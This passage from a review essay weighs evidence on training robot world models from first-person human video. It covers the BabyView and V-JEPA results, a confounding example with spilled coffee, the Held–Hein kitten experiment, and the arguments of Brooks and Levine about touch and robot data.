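Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView and examined where in the picture its prediction errors occurred. The model scored in the mid-50s on IntPhys and about 50 per cent on another benchmark, Physical Concepts. The older SAYCam model seemed to do much better on one part of Physical Concepts, scoring about 80 per cent at detecting breaks in an object's path. When Xu and Cai counted only the error in the region where the break occurred, its score fell to 54 per cent, because most of its apparent success had come from unrelated parts of the picture. The same correction raised the score of a large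 V-JEPA model trained on web video from about 68 to 73 per cent. But that model had processed about 100 times as many clips as the BabyView model, so its higher score isn't evidence that web video is better training data than first-person video.

A network trained with a different method learned much more from the same children's footage. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of frames less than half a second apart. The network receives all of the first frame and a random 10 per cent of the second frame, and predicts the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network has to use the few visible patches of the second frame to infer what moved.

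The tests used short scenes in which a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. The network trained on BabyView was right nearly 100 per cent of the time in most categories, and a version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well. V-JEPA 2 reached that level when trained on its usual web video, but not when trained on BabyView. The BabyView footage evidently contained enough information, but how much of it a model could use depended on the training method.

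The test was fairly easy. The network received the hand's final position, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. If a hand pushes a cup 5 cm to the right, a prediction that moves the cup 3 cm in the same direction could pass. The scenes didn't test whether the network had learned that hidden objects persist or that heavy objects move differently from light ones.

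Aw and colleagues also trained the same network on about 670 hours of Kinetics, which makes this the cleanest comparison of footage. That version also scored close to 100 per cent in most categories. First-person video was therefore enough to teach this kind of expectation but had no visible advantage. The test could hardly have revealed one, because both versions scored so near the maximum. Kinetics is also far more varied, which could have hidden a benefit of the first-person viewpoint.

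None of these experiments used video of adults at work. A factory worker's camera records hours of skilled handling, while a lot of a child's footage is recorded as the child is carried around. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) compares BabyView, *Ego4D* and tutorial videos, but it is about learning to connect vision and language. Repeating the comparison with physics tests and equal training on each source would show much more about what the viewpoint contributes.

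### Why watching is not intervening

A model that predicts outcomes correctly may still lead a robot to choose the wrong action. Suppose a collection contains 100 clips of people carrying opaque cups across a room. In 50 clips the cup is full and the person walks slowly, and coffee spills in two of them. In the other 50 the cup is empty and the person walks fast, and nothing spills.

A naive learner that can't see into the cups learns that speed prevents spills, because slow walking led to spills 4 per cent of the time and fast walking never did. The cups' contents are what statisticians call a confounder, since they affected both how fast people chose to walk and whether anything spilled.

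Two spills are too few for the learner to be confident. If speed and contents made no difference, both spills would involve slow walkers about a quarter of the time. But more video of the same kind makes the problem worse. With 10,000 clips in the same proportions, there would be 200 spills among the slow walkers and none among the fast ones, and the learner would be almost certain of the wrong conclusion.

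This kind of learner could still make good predictions about people. If someone in a new clip walks quickly across the room with a cup, the cup is probably empty and nothing will spill. But if a robot uses the model to plan how to carry its own full cup, the model treats high speed as a sign that the cup is empty. It therefore predicts no spill, and a planner would choose the fastest route.

The robot needs the probability of a spill when it sets the speed itself, whatever is in the cup. Statisticians write this with the word "do":

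$$P(\text{spill}\mid do(\text{fast})) = P(\text{spill}\mid \text{fast, full})\,P(\text{full}) + P(\text{spill}\mid \text{fast, empty})\,P(\text{empty})$$

The video supplies only some of these numbers:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Full cup | 2 spills in 50 | No clips |
| Empty cup | No clips | 0 spills in 50 |

Glass cups would partly solve the problem, because the learner would see that every cup carried quickly was empty and stop treating speed as the reason they didn't spill. But it would still have no clips of a full cup carried quickly. A larger and more varied collection might include someone hurrying with a full cup, unless the filters for tidy, successful actions had removed that clip. A model might also learn how liquid behaves from other scenes, such as people running with buckets, and apply it to coffee. This is the best argument for video, but it depends on the cause being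 visible somewhere in the footage.

Robot trials would supply the missing data directly. Suppose the robot carries 20 full cups quickly and spills 12. Half of all cups are full and empty ones can't spill, so the chance of a spill at high speed is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. At low speed, using the video's figure for full cups, it is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2 per cent. These 20 trials reverse the conclusion drawn from the 100 clips. The robot still doesn't have to test slow walking, because the video provides that figure, assuming the robot carries a cup about as steadily as a person does.

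Recording the actions does not solve the problem by itself. A perfect log of every wearer's walking speed would not change the table, because people would still have chosen their speed to suit the cup. Teleoperation has the same weakness, since an operator who filled the cup will steer the robot slowly, and a policy that copies the commands can learn the same false lesson. Known actions solve the problem only if they were chosen independently of the hidden contents, for example by a coin toss. A robot's sensors can also reveal the contents, because 300 grams of coffee add about 3 newtons to the force its arm needs to lift the cup.

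World models can learn to use the actions they receive. Hristov and colleagues tested three that had been trained with recorded actions on simple simulated tasks. They gave the models correct actions, no actions or reversed actions for the same observed outcome, and the models' prediction errors rose when the actions were wrong. A small set of robot recordings was enough to turn V-JEPA 2 from a passive video model into one that could plan.

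Aw and colleagues made some progress without any recorded actions. To find out which pixels belong to a cup, they move one small patch of it in the second frame and see which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. This amounts to asking what would happen if something pushed the cup there. It works because the parts of a cup move together no matter who pushes it or why. But the patch doesn't show everything that determines whether coffee in the cup would spill.

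### The kittens in the carousel

People who think that learning requires action often cite a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put pairs of them in a lighted carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow side and an apparent drop. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

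The kitten experiment appeals to critics of first-person video because the passive kitten saw the results of another animal's movements without making any of its own. Footage from a head-worn camera gives a video model roughly the same kind of experience.

Other researchers had trouble repeating the result. In 1988, one group gave passive kittens something to pay attention to, such as toy cars racing around a track, and the kittens learned to recognise the drop without walking. The passive kittens in the original experiment may have failed to learn because they weren't paying attention, rather than because they weren't walking. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because training uses every clip it receives.

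The experiment is also weak evidence about robots that watch first and act later. In a follow-up, passive kittens learned a simple visual skill once they could walk, but they took longer than kittens that had been active throughout. Robots, by contrast, usually need fewer demonstrations after pretraining on human video.

Passive video can even teach a form of the depth perception that the carousel's passenger kittens lacked. Aw and colleagues' network, trained only on BabyView, judged which of two points was farther away with over 90 per cent accuracy, although it needed views from two cameras. Judging a distance is easier than using it to decide where to step. The kitten experiment is a reason for caution about whether watching can teach that second skill, but it isn't evidence that watching teaches nothing about space.

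### The argument from touch

To handle a delicate object, a robot has to apply the right force as well as predict what its action will do. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that robots can't learn to apply the right force by watching people. Brooks has built robots for decades and founded several robot companies. He also has a commercial stake in the question, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. He mainly criticizes Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train humanoids on video of people at work.

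Brooks's central example is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she takes about four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling to turn it around. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and muscles and tendons also sense force, but video doesn't record any of these signals.

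Brooks also argues that engineers put the data for speech recognition, image labelling and language models into a form that suited the problem before any learning began, though supporters of machine learning often say these systems learned everything from raw data. Speech software, for example, usually splits sound into short slices and frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible over a wire. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch, so Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. They may also be teaching robots the wrong thing, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas a typical policy maps what the robot senses now to what it does next.

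The match experiment is good evidence that touch helps during a task, but weaker evidence about what training data must contain. The woman had learned to strike matches with full feeling in her fingers, and the anaesthetic took away a sense she was used to relying on. She still lit the match eventually. A robot could learn from video without sound or touch data how matches, boxes and hands usually move, then use its own touch sensors when it picks up a match.

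### When a robot can manage without touch

Several robots trained on human video have since done contact tasks without touch sensing. A robot from Wang, He and colleagues opened a tap, and the one in *EgoScale* used tongs and a syringe. These results weaken Brooks's claim that watching hands move can't contribute much to dexterity.

Such tasks may succeed because they tolerate a wide range of forces. Suppose two fingers hold a cup of mass *m* from opposite sides, and μ is the coefficient of friction. Each finger has to press with at least

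$$N_{\min} = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a full cup of 400 grams and a μ of 0.5, this is about 3.9 newtons. A ceramic mug of that weight can easily withstand 20 newtons, so a robot that always squeezes with 20 will hold it whether it is full or empty, and doesn't need to feel anything. Now suppose the cup is thin plastic and buckles at 5 newtons. The grip has to stay between 3.9 and 5. If the cup gets wet and μ falls to 0.35, the minimum rises to 5.6 newtons, and no squeeze will hold it without crushing it. The robot would have to put a finger underneath. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest why a vision-only policy might handle mugs well and fail with disposable cups.

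Brooks makes a similar distinction, quoting the roboticist Benjie Holson. Holson estimates from videos that current robots are precise to about 1 to 3 cm. That is enough for folding towels and T-shirts, which also takes little force at the wrist. A robot's success rate at folding laundry is therefore poor evidence of how well it could handle matches.

A small amount of robot data can supply some of the missing force. Many robot joints behave roughly like springs, pulling towards the position they have been told to reach. If *K* is the stiffness of the spring, the force on an object is approximately

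$$F \approx K\,(x_{\text{command}} - x_{\text{actual}})$$

If a robot finger with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre touches a cup but is commanded to move 2 cm further, it presses with 10 newtons. A robot demonstration includes this command, so a policy that copies it also copies a grip that worked, even if no sensor measured the force. This may be one reason why a few demonstrations help so much. But the copied grip suits the object in the demonstration, and a heavier or more fragile cup that looks the same would need a different grip.

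The other obvious reply to Brooks is to add touch, as the glove datasets do. Brooks welcomes such work and describes a device from MIT that fixes a robot hand to a person's glove, about 10 cm from their own hand. The person's fingers steer the robot's fingers, and sensors in the robot's fingers record what they touch. The person also feels some of the force through the joints. Such data could answer the complaint about missing touch, but it lacks the main advantage of video, that people can record it while doing their ordinary work.

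Brooks's point about missing forces still largely holds after the 2026 results. More human video didn't consistently improve Yuan and colleagues' fingertip predictions, and Dong and colleagues' world models still made obvious mistakes about handled objects. His point about preparing the data looks stronger than it did, though not because of touch. Wang, He and colleagues got most of their improvement on one task from the relative positions of hands and objects, the sort of hand-designed input that Brooks says earlier successes relied on. Laboratory success rates can't settle his forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away, because it is about business as well as physics.

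### Substitutes for robot data

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, raised a different objection in the 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. A spork combines a spoon and a fork but doesn't do either job very well. Levine uses the word for substitutes for real robot data, including simulation, handheld grippers and human video. He argues that they can add useful knowledge but can't replace experience from the robot itself. His company makes robot models, so he also has a stake in the answer.

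Levine argues that human video helps only with behaviour that a person can show, that the robot can carry out, and that the model treats as the same whether a person or a robot performs it. He expects this overlap to shrink as models improve, because they get better at distinguishing a hand from a gripper. Engineers can hide the difference, for instance by drawing a gripper over the hand, but this also removes information that the model could have used to generalise.

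Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues found that human video helped Physical Intelligence's own model more as its robot pretraining became more varied, which is evidence against the shrinking overlap. A capable model may be able to tell a hand from a gripper and still recognise that both are sorting eggs. But the experiment also supports the claim that human video is a supplement, because it didn't help without enough robot pretraining.

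The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to hide the difference between people and robots. Training a network to represent the two alike hurt results in Li, Prakash and colleagues' experiments, as Levine's argument would predict. Wang, He and colleagues hid the difference and needed no robot demonstrations. Their system is the clearest exception to the rule that a robot needs its own data, although it can't represent an object slipping in its grip.

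One reader of Levine's essay objected that human video may be a better substitute than he allows. A robot with humanlike fingers is arguably more similar to a person than to a robot with a two-jawed gripper, so human video could become more useful as robot hands improve. The contrast between *EgoScale*'s results with five-fingered hands and Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues' results with grippers fits this view.

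Another reader called the essay's main claim a tautology, since the best training data for a task obviously comes from the task itself, and said the useful question is how much of that data a robot needs. The amount has varied widely so far. GR00T 2, which had already trained on a lot of teleoperation data, needed only five demonstrations of each new task. Sun and colleagues' robot couldn't learn to fold cloth from 20 demonstrations until its training also included other robot tasks.
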